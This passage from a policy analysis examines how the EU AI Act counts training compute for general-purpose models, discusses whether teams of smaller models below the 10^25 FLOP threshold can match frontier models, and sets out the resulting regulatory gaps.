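Erben and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum instead of the sum could hide compute, and say regulators might have to return to the sum if developers exploited this. The Commission's rule is safer against such exploitation, even if it sometimes covers a mediocre model. Neither rule for combined parameters applies to models that stay separate and only work together when someone runs them, and Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of those models.

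Auxiliary models help train the main model but don't become part of the finished product. A reward model, for example, scores answers so that the main model can learn which ones people prefer. The Commission excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models. Erben and colleagues usually exclude it too, but they count the compute used to run an auxiliary model if its output depends on the model being trained. They also count the compute used to train it when the two models improve each other, as in older image generators where one network made pictures and a second tried to spot the fakes.

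Their main example is Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. In one stage of its post-training, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, with an earlier version of itself as a reference. Running the reference and training the model took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, and raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. That is too little compute to matter for a count near 10^25 FLOP. But Erben and colleagues warn that techniques like this, which use little compute, can strongly affect particular abilities, and they would let the regulator ask for details even when the amount is tiny.

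### Failed runs and inference

The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learned from it, including exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. Erben and colleagues likewise exclude discarded branches of development. Without this exclusion, a company that experiments a lot would report much more compute than a rival that copied its methods, even if their models were identical. The exclusion depends on whether the results went into the model. The Commission counts the compute spent on rejected samples if the round of data generation succeeded, but not the compute spent on a whole round that failed. A disappointing training run still counts if the final model reuses its parameters.

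Evaluations and adversarial testing are exempt because they only diagnose the model. "Recomputation of activations", in which the software discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later, is also exempt. The chips still perform these repeated calculations, so a provider that estimates compute from hardware usage may have to subtract them.

Compute used to run the finished model for users does not count. Inference during training does, such as generating attempts in reinforcement learning or producing private synthetic data. As more of training consists of generating and checking answers, inference will make up a larger share of the total.

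### When a new version is still the same model

Compute accumulates over a model's life, so the count also depends on when one model ends and the next begins. The Commission starts the lifecycle at the large pre-training run that gives the model its general abilities. Any later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model, whether before or after release. For example, if Z.ai built GLM-5.2 on GLM-5, the two would count as one model, and the extra training would add to GLM-5's total.

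This is sensible, since a provider could otherwise restart the count with every update. It is less clear how to treat a small model (the student) that a provider distils from its own large one (the teacher). The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries of a model, and says it therefore understands "model" broadly. On that reading, the student might be a later stage of the teacher and share its status. But the annex excludes the teacher's training from the student's compute, which would be pointless if they were always the same model. A student with its own large pre-training run presumably starts a new lifecycle, but the guidelines are unclear on whether one made by shrinking the teacher does too.

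### The one-third rule for other companies

When another company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The criterion is relative because the same additional data takes more compute to process on a larger model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 5.2 trillion extra tokens if the modifier updates all the parameters. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original compute, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

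A company whose changes to an ordinary general-purpose model cross the threshold must document only those changes and the data used for them. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modified one is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk. Control over the parameters may help decide who the modifier is, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model that stays on the original provider's servers.

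A third of the original model's compute is a lot for a modification. DeepSeek put about 20% of R1's compute into post-training, which is about a quarter of what it had used to train V3. If another company had turned V3 into R1 in the same way, it would not have met the criterion, even though the change was large enough to make R1 famous. The preference training of Tülu 405B used about 1/25,000 of the compute needed to meet the criterion for Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently qualify and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a smaller modification as significant, but a modifier has little reason to expect this.

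The rules also leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and its provider adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, so the provider has to notify the Commission. If another company adds the same amount instead, it does not become a provider under the criterion, because it has used less than a third of the original compute. The original provider isn't responsible for the change either, so apparently nobody has to notify the Commission, even though the model would be just as capable.

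### What outsiders can check

An outsider who downloads an open model can count its parameters, one of the two figures in the formula. They cannot tell from the download how many tokens the model was trained on, which is the other figure, or how much synthetic data the developer discarded. For a closed model, even the number of parameters is usually secret.

Providers must normally record their training compute, training time and energy use in the technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. Free and open-source models below the upper tier are exempt from this documentation, so the compute figure is missing for many of the models where it would be most useful. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

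To check a declared total, Erben and colleagues would compare the hardware and architecture estimates with each other and with a third based on energy use. They would treat a more than tenfold discrepancy as evidence of non-compliance. That might expose a large misstatement, but a much smaller one could hide a model that crosses the threshold. GLM-5, for example, would need less than 50% more compute to reach it, and even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A provider that falsified all its figures consistently would also pass.

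The energy figures may also be hard to get. In October 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy consumption, and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims for such data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence from their billing and monitoring records, which also show how a customer's chips are connected. These records don't help much when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need cooperation from other governments or from the companies. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for records to support its declaration.

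Finding training runs that nobody has declared is harder still. Erben and colleagues discuss mapping large computing clusters and making cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach the Act's threshold in three days. A cluster of about 3,400 H100s would take three months, so a map used to enforce the Act would have to include much smaller clusters than the US order covered.

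Regulators could also look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. They could do this without access to the company, but they would mostly flag unusually efficient developers. For example, the compute estimate based on DeepSeek-V2's test scores was far too high, but there was no suggestion that DeepSeek had misreported its compute. A high score is a reason to ask questions, but it is far from proof of a false declaration.

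Employees know what their company actually ran, and Article 87 of the Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for anonymous reports. The most reliable check they consider would be chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but the technology does not exist yet and would need the agreement of chip makers and governments around the world.

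## Can several smaller models together match one large model?

When separate models work together only at run time, the training compute of each is counted separately, so a system's models can total more than 10^25 FLOP without any one of them exceeding the threshold. How much that matters depends on what such systems can do.

On some tasks, a group of small models can do what none of them can do alone, and occasionally it matches a larger model. This mostly happens when the task splits into small steps or when a program can score the results. Nobody seems to have shown that a group of models below the compute threshold can match the leading models across a wide range of tasks.

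Much of the evidence comes from research on "multi-agent" systems, which do not always combine different models. An agent is a model that works in a loop with instructions and tools, so ten agents may be ten copies of the same model. Several of the best-known experiments use copies of one model, in some cases a very large one. These experiments are good evidence about what a model gains when its copies are organised to work together, but weaker evidence about whether small models can replace a large one.

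### Ways of sharing the work

Developers combine models in four main ways, often several at once:

- Routing sends each request to the model most likely to handle it well. In one method tested in *You're Hired* (2026), a language model reads a description of each team member and picks the best match for the question.
- Voting puts the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and takes the commonest answer.
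- Checking has one model examine another's answer and accept it, reject it or send it back.
- Division splits a long task into steps and gives each step to a different model or a fresh copy.

Routing can't make a system better at a given request than its best member, so it improves capability only if the members have different strengths. Companies often use it just to save money. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) cites savings of more than $150,000 a year, at 100,000 requests a day, for systems that send simple requests to cheap models but still use frontier models for the hard ones.

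A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 is a single model, although its name resembles that of one of the methods below. Its developer trains all its blocks of parameters together. In the four methods above, by contrast, each model has its own parameters and could work by itself, and the models exchange only text.

*MoCo* (2026) compares many methods of combining models, which beat the best single model in 61% of settings. Some of the more successful methods, though, merge the models into one. Routing did less well, possibly because a larger pool gives the router more chances to choose badly.

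### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose a task has 100 steps, every step has to succeed, and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that it completes the task is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Now suppose the system makes three independent attempts at each step and goes with the majority. The majority is right if all three attempts are right or exactly two are:

0.99^3 + 3 × 0.99^2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

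0.9997^100 ≈ 0.97

Tripling the computation cut the failure rate from 63% to 3%. A model making single attempts would have to make about a thirtieth as many errors to do as well.

Voting helps here because each attempt is much more likely to be right than wrong. If each attempt had a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three would be right only 35% of the time. Open questions are an exception, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains. If 40% of the attempts give the right answer and the other 60% are spread over many wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common.

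The calculation also assumes that the attempts fail independently. If all three always fail on the same steps, the chance of completing the task stays at 37%, even though the user pays three times as much.

A more realistic assumption is that the attempts share some of their errors. Suppose that every attempt fails in the same way on one step in 200, and that each attempt also has an independent error rate of one in 200. A single attempt at a step is still right about 99% of the time. With three attempts per step, the whole task succeeds about 60% of the time, and no number of extra attempts could raise this above 61%.

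A common formula expresses the loss as a number of effective votes, where N is the number of attempts and r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Even a million would be equivalent to no more than 3.3. In a mathematics contest the paper describes, giving each attempt a different strategy did not solve this problem. The contest allowed five hours on one chip, and when the number of attempts per problem rose from eight to 32, the score of the open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 31 to 26 because each attempt had less time.

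### How often different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies fail on many of the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. The gain from combining small models by voting may therefore shrink as the models improve. Distillation could increase the overlap, because models distilled from the same teacher model may learn the same mistakes.

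*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect router would have easily beaten every individual model. But some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses, and a real router won't always pick a model that is right. Comparing the models' reasoning might close part of the gap between a real router and a perfect one. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes this as an alternative to counting votes.

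A committee of models would still make some errors however many members it had, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which used votes from 28 models on four tasks to model the effect of shared errors.

Checking has the same problem. In principle, a checker that caught nine out of ten errors and never rejected a good answer would cut a 1% error rate to about 0.1%, and the 100-step task would succeed about 90% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers. The best judge was right about 89.5% of the time. Combining three judges raised this by only 0.06%, because the best judges mostly made the same mistakes. Letting them debate made the results worse.

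A judge that is wrong 10% of the time would still be useful in a long task, but wasteful. If it rejected 10% of correct steps and accepted 10% of wrong ones, and 1% of all steps were wrong, only about one in twelve of the steps it rejected would be wrong, so the system would spend most of its retries on correct steps.

### Mixture-of-Agents and its critics

The experiment that made combined models popular, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used six open models, all of them old by now. Each model answered the request, then read all six answers and wrote an improved version. One of the six, Qwen1.5-110B, then combined the improved versions into a single reply. This takes 13 model calls instead of one.

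On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions, the system scored 65.1%. GPT-4o, the previous leader, scored 57.5%, and the best of the six models scored 51.3% alone. Each score is how often a judge based on GPT-4 preferred the reply being tested over one from an earlier version of GPT-4, adjusted for length. A cheaper version of the system with one fewer round scored 59.3%.

The component models were probably all below the threshold. The paper gives only their parameter counts, but a dense model with 110 billion parameters needs about 15 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Llama-3-70B would have needed 24 trillion, about 50% more than Meta later used for Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o was probably above the threshold, although OpenAI has not published its training compute. So this looks like a case of small models beating a large one.

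The test is an unreliable measure of capability. A year later, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* that a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters scored 76.7% on the test by itself. Such a small model is unlikely to have been more capable than GPT-4o. Its fine-tuning had probably trained it to write the kind of reply that the judge rated highly. On MT-Bench, another test with a GPT-4 judge, the Mixture-of-Agents system scored 9.25 out of 10, between GPT-4o at 9.19 and GPT-4 Turbo at 9.31.

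Li and colleagues also questioned whether the improvement came from mixing different models. When Qwen1.5-110B combined six answers from WizardLM, the best of the six models, the result scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% when the answers came from six different models. After more than 200 further experiments, they concluded that variety helps but the quality of the answers matters more, and that weak models lower that quality.

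Wang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion because six different models together scored 61.3%, while six answers from one model scored 56.7%. But that one model seems to have been Qwen1.5-110B, which wasn't the best at proposing answers. In their results, WizardLM scored 63.8% in that role, higher than the six different models together.

Li and colleagues tested 13 mixtures of three small models, one good at general knowledge, one at code and one at mathematics. On each subject, repeated answers from the right specialist beat every mixture. On code, for example, the specialist's answers reached 50.8% and the best mixture 47.0%. When the test combined all three subjects, where mixtures should have had their best chance, only two of the 13 did better, by at most 0.35%. These results support routing each question to a specialist more than they support mixing the models, at least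 when the subject is easy to recognise.

### A million steps without an error

On some tasks, division can achieve much more than mixing. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that write out the whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks (31 or 63 moves).

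Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of gpt-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The copy saw the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was ahead by k votes. If p is the chance that a vote is right, s is the number of steps, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance of finishing without an error is:

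(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly the rate observed for short responses, a single attempt per move would almost certainly lead to a mistake somewhere in the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes for each move gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The system used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without a mistake.

The errors were not completely independent. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs had no errors in common. Over the full million, however, some moves went wrong much more often than chance would explain, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were often signs of confused reasoning. This removed some of the shared errors.

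The system also needed more than three million calls to the model, but a more advanced model would have cost thousands of dollars more even if it had made no errors.

OpenAI has not published gpt-4.1-mini's training compute, so outsiders can't be sure whether it was below the threshold. Meyerson and colleagues projected that gpt-oss-20b would have been even cheaper, but they didn't use it for the full run because its hosting service was less reliable. That model has 3.6 billion active parameters, according to *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), and would have needed about 460 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula. A model below the threshold could therefore probably have completed the task, though this rests on a projection.

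The experiment tested careful execution. The prompt supplied the strategy, a short computer program could solve the same puzzle, and every agent was a copy of one model. The result is good evidence that a model's failure on a long task may come from small, correctable errors rather than a lack of ability at each step. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has instructions for.

The task also had to be split into very small pieces. If each copy handled many moves, two votes would agree only if the whole sequence matched, which becomes rare as the sequence gets longer. Under the paper's cost formula, giving each copy 1,000 moves instead of one would make the task more than 10,000 times as expensive at an error rate of 1% per move.

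### When teams help and when they hurt

Most work doesn't come with such a neat list of steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six more realistic tests. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs. In the others, the agents worked under a coordinator, discussed the task as equals, or did both. The study used nine models and covered 260 combinations of model, test and organisation.

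The table shows how often a single agent succeeded, averaged over the models, and the relative change in that success rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

| Test | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
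| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average effect was −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. A question about a merger is easy to divide, because one agent can read regulatory news while others study company filings and the effect on operations. In the Minecraft test, an agent working alone could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, and then spent its effort on messages.

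These results don't directly show whether small models can replace a large one. In most of the combinations, the team consisted of copies of one commercial model. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study doesn't report their training compute, but the largest were probably above the threshold. The 81% gain on financial analysis therefore partly reflects how much frontier models benefit from being well organised.

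Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 pairs of model and test in software repair and command-line work, but it is only a rough guide. In financial analysis, OpenAI's models succeeded 46.5% of the time alone, and their success rate rose by 70% under a coordinator. The statistical effect behind the rule is also no longer significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six tests.

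If the rule holds, small models have more to gain from being combined than large ones do, because they fail more often alone. Even when combined, they may still perform worse than a large model.

### What coordination costs

In the Google and MIT study, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average. Teams took from 11.4 turns, when the agents worked separately, to 44.3, when they had both a coordinator and direct discussion. Teams were also 1.6 to 5 times less efficient, measured by success per token.

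The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents, and extrapolating the trend gives about 157 turns for a team of ten. Other work on software development has found that gains level off or reverse as teams grow, according to *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026).

Kim and colleagues gave every system the same budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so a team that sent more messages had fewer tokens left for the task itself. This is the fairest way to compare methods of organisation, but it probably understates what a team could do if a developer paid for more tokens. The Act's threshold does not limit spending on running a model.

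Other studies that equalised budgets mostly found small benefits or none. *PACE* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, with 23 models and 5,500 runs, debate between agents often did no better than majority voting. In another, consensus among agents used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction but was no more accurate. Some of the earlier gains from teams may have come from using more compute for inference, which can also improve a single model.

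*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A message can only pass on information its writer already had, so each handover between agents may lose information but can't add any. The paper tests this argument on questions that require linking several facts. With equal reasoning budgets, single agents matched or beat teams in all three model families. By the same argument, teams should become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team has a larger reasoning budget.

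High running costs don't rule out a combination of small models, because each call can be very cheap. *Agentic Routing* (2026) frames the decision as one between a strong model, a cheap model and several cheap models together, where the best option depends on prices and the task.

### Five small models and an automatic scorer

In the most direct test of small models against larger ones, *Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) combined five open models from different companies, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The models had to write machine-learning programs for 22 old competitions from the website Kaggle, such as classifying images or cleaning up noisy pictures.

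In each of 200 rounds, all five models received the best program so far, with its author's notes and a list of recent crashes, and each wrote a new version. The system ran all five versions, scored them on practice data and kept the best if it was an improvement. Each larger model worked the same way, but alone. The table gives the average share of the starting program's test error that each system removed.

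| System | Error removed | Medals in 22 competitions | Cost per competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models together | 38.1% | 4 | $1.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, the best of the five, alone | 27.6% | 3 | $0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 2 | $0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B | 41.4% | 6 | $1.90 |

In the typical competition, the group's final program had 16.7% less error than Llama 3.3 70B's and 7.1% more than Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B's. A full run of the group cost more than a run of Llama, but the group usually beat Llama's final result within the first round, for about ten cents.

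This works because a scorer runs every program, whereas in a vote a good answer from one model can lose to a mistake that the others share. With a scorer, one good program is enough, so even a model whose programs usually crash can contribute. Only 8% of the programs that Ministral 8B wrote alone ran, yet it accounted for 21% of the group's total improvement.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from having different models. The group wrote 1,000 programs per competition and each single model only 200, so some of the gain may come from making more attempts. The group's results were 5.8% better than its best member's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that the group did as well as its best member without anyone having to know in advance which model that was, which is useful in practice.

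The component models were almost certainly below the threshold. The largest, Gemma 3 12B, would have needed nearly 140 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The larger models they were compared with were probably below it too. Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B, with only about ten billion active parameters, would have needed about 167 trillion tokens. Llama 3.3 70B is a less certain case because it would have needed 24 trillion. The experiment therefore mostly compares small models below the threshold with larger models that are also below it.

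Nananukul and Kejriwal report that the best systems built on frontier models win medals in up to 80% of these competitions, while the group of five small models won medals in 18%. Not all of the gap is due to the models, because the frontier systems had 12 to 24 hours per attempt and the small models ran their programs on a laptop. But the gap is still large, even though the task suits the method unusually well.

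A second task, speeding up a small piece of code for a simulated chip, gave mixed results. None of the five models made any real progress alone. Together they cut the running time by 11.1% when the feedback showed only that a version was wrong, and by 8.3% when it also identified the failed check. Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B cut it by 30.5% with the sparser feedback but made no improvement with the fuller feedback. These results are too erratic to read much into either comparison, but the group did make progress that its members could not make alone.

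### Which tasks divide well

Work divides well when its parts are mostly independent and someone can check whether each part is right. Searching through company filings, testing many candidate programs and following a known procedure all have these features to some degree. Planning is hard to divide well because each move changes the situation for the next, and an agent that sees only its own part can make a choice that ruins the rest.

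Other tasks need an ability that none of the small models has. If no model in a group knows a fact, voting won't help. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which uses linguistics olympiad problems about unfamiliar languages, comes close to measuring this limit. The organisers pooled the answers of medium-sized open models and used the official solutions to select the best ones, which no real system could do. The selected answers scored about ten points higher than the best single model in the pool, enough to match some larger open models, but all the open systems remained far below the frontier.

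Using several small models also requires dividing the task into steps, which people had done beforehand in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. Meyerson and colleagues also had models split long-number multiplication problems themselves, and they call the first results promising. For a task such as designing an experiment, finding a good division may be most of the difficulty. A developer could use a frontier model for the planning and small models for the rest, but the system would then contain a model above the threshold.

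Even a strong planner may not make up for weak workers. Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that combined strong and weak models on web research. Teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the strong model, while those that discussed the task as equals scored two points higher. In teams with a coordinator, the ability of the agents that did the searching mattered most. With Anthropic's models, a team with a weak coordinator and strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for an all-strong team.

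## How does the AI Act treat a system built from several models below the line?

The AI Act applies its systemic-risk duties to individual models, and only a model's provider has to meet them. If a system combines several models that are each below the threshold, their total training compute has no legal effect, however well the system performs. In its published answers to companies, the European Commission says it does not expect the provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the safety and security duties, unless the Commission has designated that model.

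A hypothetical system contains five specialist language models, each trained separately with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the threshold. A dense model with 50 billion parameters would need that much compute to train on about 13 trillion tokens. One model plans the work, and the other four write code, do mathematics, search documents and check results. Together, the five models took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twice the threshold.

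Chapter V applies only to general-purpose models, so a sufficiently specialized model falls outside it. The models in the example are probably general enough. The European Commission's guidelines treat code as a kind of text, and a model trained on a broad range of text can usually do much more than its main task. But if the mathematics model could do nothing except mathematics, its provider would have no obligations under Chapter V. The Commission couldn't designate the model either, because it can designate only general-purpose models.

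The table shows who has which duties in four versions of the example, assuming the Commission has not designated any of the models. The "basic duties" are the four that Article 53 places on every provider.

| How the system comes about | Duties for the models | Duties for the system | Who must assess systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company trains and sells all five | Basic duties for each model | The same company | Nobody, if each model had its own pre-training run |
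| Five companies supply one model each | Basic duties, each company for its own model | The company that builds the product | Nobody |
| A company combines five openly released models | Copyright policy and training summary, each developer for its own model | The company that combines them | Nobody |
| One of the five models is above the threshold | All eight duties for the large model, basic duties for the others | The company that builds the product | The provider of the large model |

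### One company trains all five

The company has to document each model and publish a summary of its training content, though one copyright policy can cover all five. If the company is based outside the Union, it must also appoint a representative in the Union before it places a model on the market. These duties apply even if it offers the models only within its own product.

The company does not have to test the five models together for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents under Article 55 or protect the parameters against theft. The gap is hardest to defend in this case because the company made all the design decisions and knows how the models share the work, so it could assess the system more easily than anyone else.

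If the company had built the same five sets of parameters into a single mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's counting rules would require adding up the compute used to train all five, and the total would exceed the threshold. A customer might not notice any difference between the two products.

The position is less clear if the five models have a common origin. Suppose the company pre-trains a base model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains five specialist versions of it with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP each. Every version has still taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP. But the European Commission regards all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If the training of every version counts towards that model, the total is:

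2 × 10^24 + 5 × (2 × 10^24) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The family of versions would then be above the threshold, while five unrelated models that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP between them would not.

It isn't certain that the Commission would add up the compute in this way. The argument for doing so is that compute accumulates over a model's life, and every version is part of that life. The argument against is that the general rule counts compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and training the coding version does not improve the mathematics version. The guidelines seem to be written for successive versions, such as an update that replaces its predecessor, and do not address versions that exist side by side.

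The Commission says it chose its broad reading of "model" to give providers legal certainty. That reading probably does so for a company that releases one update after another, but a company with five parallel versions still doesn't know whether to report 4 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25.

### Five companies supply one model each

Suppose a sixth company buys access to the models and builds the product. Each supplier must tell the sixth company what its own model can and cannot do. No supplier has to find out which other models its own will work with, and the sixth company receives a description of each of the five models but no description of the combined system.

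The sixth company is not the provider of any model, because the suppliers had already placed the models on the market. According to the European Commission's answers, Chapter V regulates only providers, while the rules for AI systems also cover importers, distributors and deployers (organisations that use a system in their work). The sixth company therefore has no duties under Chapter V, which was written for the most capable AI, even though it knows most about the combination.

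There is an exception for models from outside the Union. If a supplier has clearly ruled out any distribution or use of its model in the Union, and the sixth company builds the model into a product for the Union market, the European Commission treats the sixth company as the model's provider. In theory, this could happen with all five models, and the sixth company would then have the basic duties for each one, but still no duty to assess systemic risk.

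The suppliers might also work together as a consortium. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider under the guidelines is usually the coordinator, or sometimes the consortium itself. This rule determines who is responsible for a jointly developed model. In the example, each supplier develops its own model, and nothing in the guidelines suggests that cooperation would make the five models count as one.

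A company that builds on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office if the provider breaks the rules. That could help the sixth company if a supplier's documentation were poor. It couldn't complain that nobody had tested the five models together, because the Act doesn't require anyone to do that.

### Someone combines openly released models

If the five developers qualify for the open-source exemption, they don't have to send the combining company any documentation, so the company has to rely on what they publish. The European Commission expects the published information on usage to cover at least the model's kinds of input and output, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a system. The combining company may therefore learn about as much as a paying customer would, except about how the models were trained.

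Many models that people call open do not qualify for the exemption. A model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. A developer also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there. The five developers in the example could therefore have different obligations, depending on their licences.

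The models in a system could also have different compliance deadlines. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. This extra time may also cover later versions from the same pre-training run, since the Commission regards them as the same model. A product launched today could therefore contain some models whose developers do not yet have to comply with Chapter V.

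The combining company will probably want to fine-tune the models so that they work well together. Under the one-third rule, it becomes the provider of a modified model only if it uses more than about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify that model. If it used 5 × 10^23 FLOP on each of the five models, it would not become the provider of any of them, even though it used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The guidelines apply the test to each model separately and have no test for changes to a group.

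The limit falls to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a fortieth of that figure, if the company cannot know or estimate how much compute the developers used. This is most likely with open models. The company could then become the provider of five modified models because the original developers had published too little about their training. Even so, none of its duties would concern systemic risk.

### One model is above the threshold

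Now suppose the planning model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the other four are unchanged. The planning model's provider then has all the duties of the upper tier, and nothing changes for the other four models.

This is the only one of the four cases in which anyone has to consider the combination, mainly because of the code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) states that its safety and security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But it adds that an assessment should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture, other software that may integrate the model, and the computing resources available when the model runs. Four specialist models that carry out the planner's instructions are clearly part of a system's architecture.

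How much this achieves depends on what the planner's provider can foresee. The provider should expect customers to pair an expensive planner with cheaper models for coding or search, a common way to save money. It can hardly foresee that one customer will add an unusual chemistry model from another company. The code's signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with companies that build on their models, which may include agreements to share information about risks. But this appears in the recitals, which explain the code's aims, and the company that builds the product may not have signed the code.

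The duty to report serious incidents may reach further, because it applies after the event. The AI Office counts serious harm as an incident if a malfunction of the model caused it, directly or indirectly. If the planner gave a bad instruction and the coding model carried it out, the planner's provider would probably have to report the harm, but the coding model's provider would not, even though its model caused the harm directly.

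Whether these duties apply does not depend on the system's capability. They would apply if a product were built around a 2023 model above the threshold, but might not if a better product were built from five efficient 2026 models.

The code also covers some factors that the threshold leaves out. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, providers carry out additional lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, which may depend on training compute, inference compute or who has access to the model. Providers may also study the capabilities of other models on the market when they analyse a risk. These measures would help with a group of sub-threshold models, but the chapter is relevant only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

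### Can the Commission designate a group?

Designation under Annex XIII seems meant to apply to one model at a time. Both the Act and the European Commission's guidelines describe designating "a general-purpose AI model", and the decision takes effect when that model's provider learns of it.

This procedure does not fit a group of models made by several companies. Designating the group would require five suppliers to comply because of a combination that none of them built and some might not know about. The designation would not place any duty on the company that built the combination, because that company is not the provider of a model.

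The Commission could presumably adopt five decisions on the same day. If one company had trained all the models, this would settle who has to comply. But the Commission would still have to justify, in each decision, why that particular model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. In the example none of them is, because they match a larger model only when they work together.

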